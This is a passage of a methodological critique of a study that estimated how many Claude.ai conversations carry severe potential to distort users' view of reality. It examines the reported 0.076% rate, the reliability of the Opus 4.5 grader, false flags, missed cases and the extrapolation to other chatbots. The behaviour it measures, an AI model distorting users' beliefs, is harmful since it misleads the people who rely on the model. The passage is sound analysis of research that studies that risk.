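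Random error is almost negligible here. A rate of 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, and the interval would be roughly 0.072–0.080%, or somewhat wider after allowing for clustering by user.

The grader, Opus 4.5, is a much bigger source of doubt. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human rating. But a grader that called every conversation mild would also be within one level on every conversation that people had not rated severe. The figure is also weak evidence about the severe category, since a conversation that the grader rated severe and a person rated moderate counts as agreement.

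For something this rare, even a tiny share of false flags matters. If the screening and rating together wrongly marked one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, this alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two thirds of the reported rate. Showing that such errors happen less than once in 10,000 conversations would require checking about 30,000 harmless ones and finding no false flags.

Missed cases, by contrast, lower the reported rate. The screening step kept almost 90% of conversations with a moderate or severe rating on any measure. If it lost a tenth of the severe cases of reality distortion, the rate would rise from 0.076% to 0.084%. Ignoring false flags, the paper's summary that such conversations are fewer than one in a thousand would then hold only if Opus 4.5 caught at least 84% of the severe cases that reached it. It may well have, but the agreement figure doesn't show that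 it did.

Sharma and colleagues warn readers not to treat the results as "high-precision estimates". The study supports a sentence such as "Claude Opus 4.5 rated about 0.08% of consumer conversations on Claude.ai in one week of December 2025 as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality." It also supports the looser claim that such conversations were rare that week, probably on the order of one in a thousand. This is a claim about real use, unlike AISI's 29.2%.

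The rate of one in 1,300 is for conversations, not users, and "potential" means that a conversation could distort someone's beliefs, whether or not it did. Writing that Claude deludes one user in 1,300 would therefore overstate the result.

The paper's historical analysis used more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate with a thumbs up or down. It found that rates rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues warn that this sample may over-represent problematic conversations. The historical rates therefore can't be used to extend the December figure to earlier months, and part of the rise may come from changes in who leaves ratings.

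Sharma and colleagues go beyond their sampling frame when they estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. The multiplication is right, but it applies Claude.ai's rate to an unnamed product, and they expect rates to differ substantially between providers. Rates also differ by subject. About 8% of Claude.ai conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some form of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of the traffic. A chatbot that people use mainly for personal advice could therefore have a far higher rate than Claude.ai, even with the same model.
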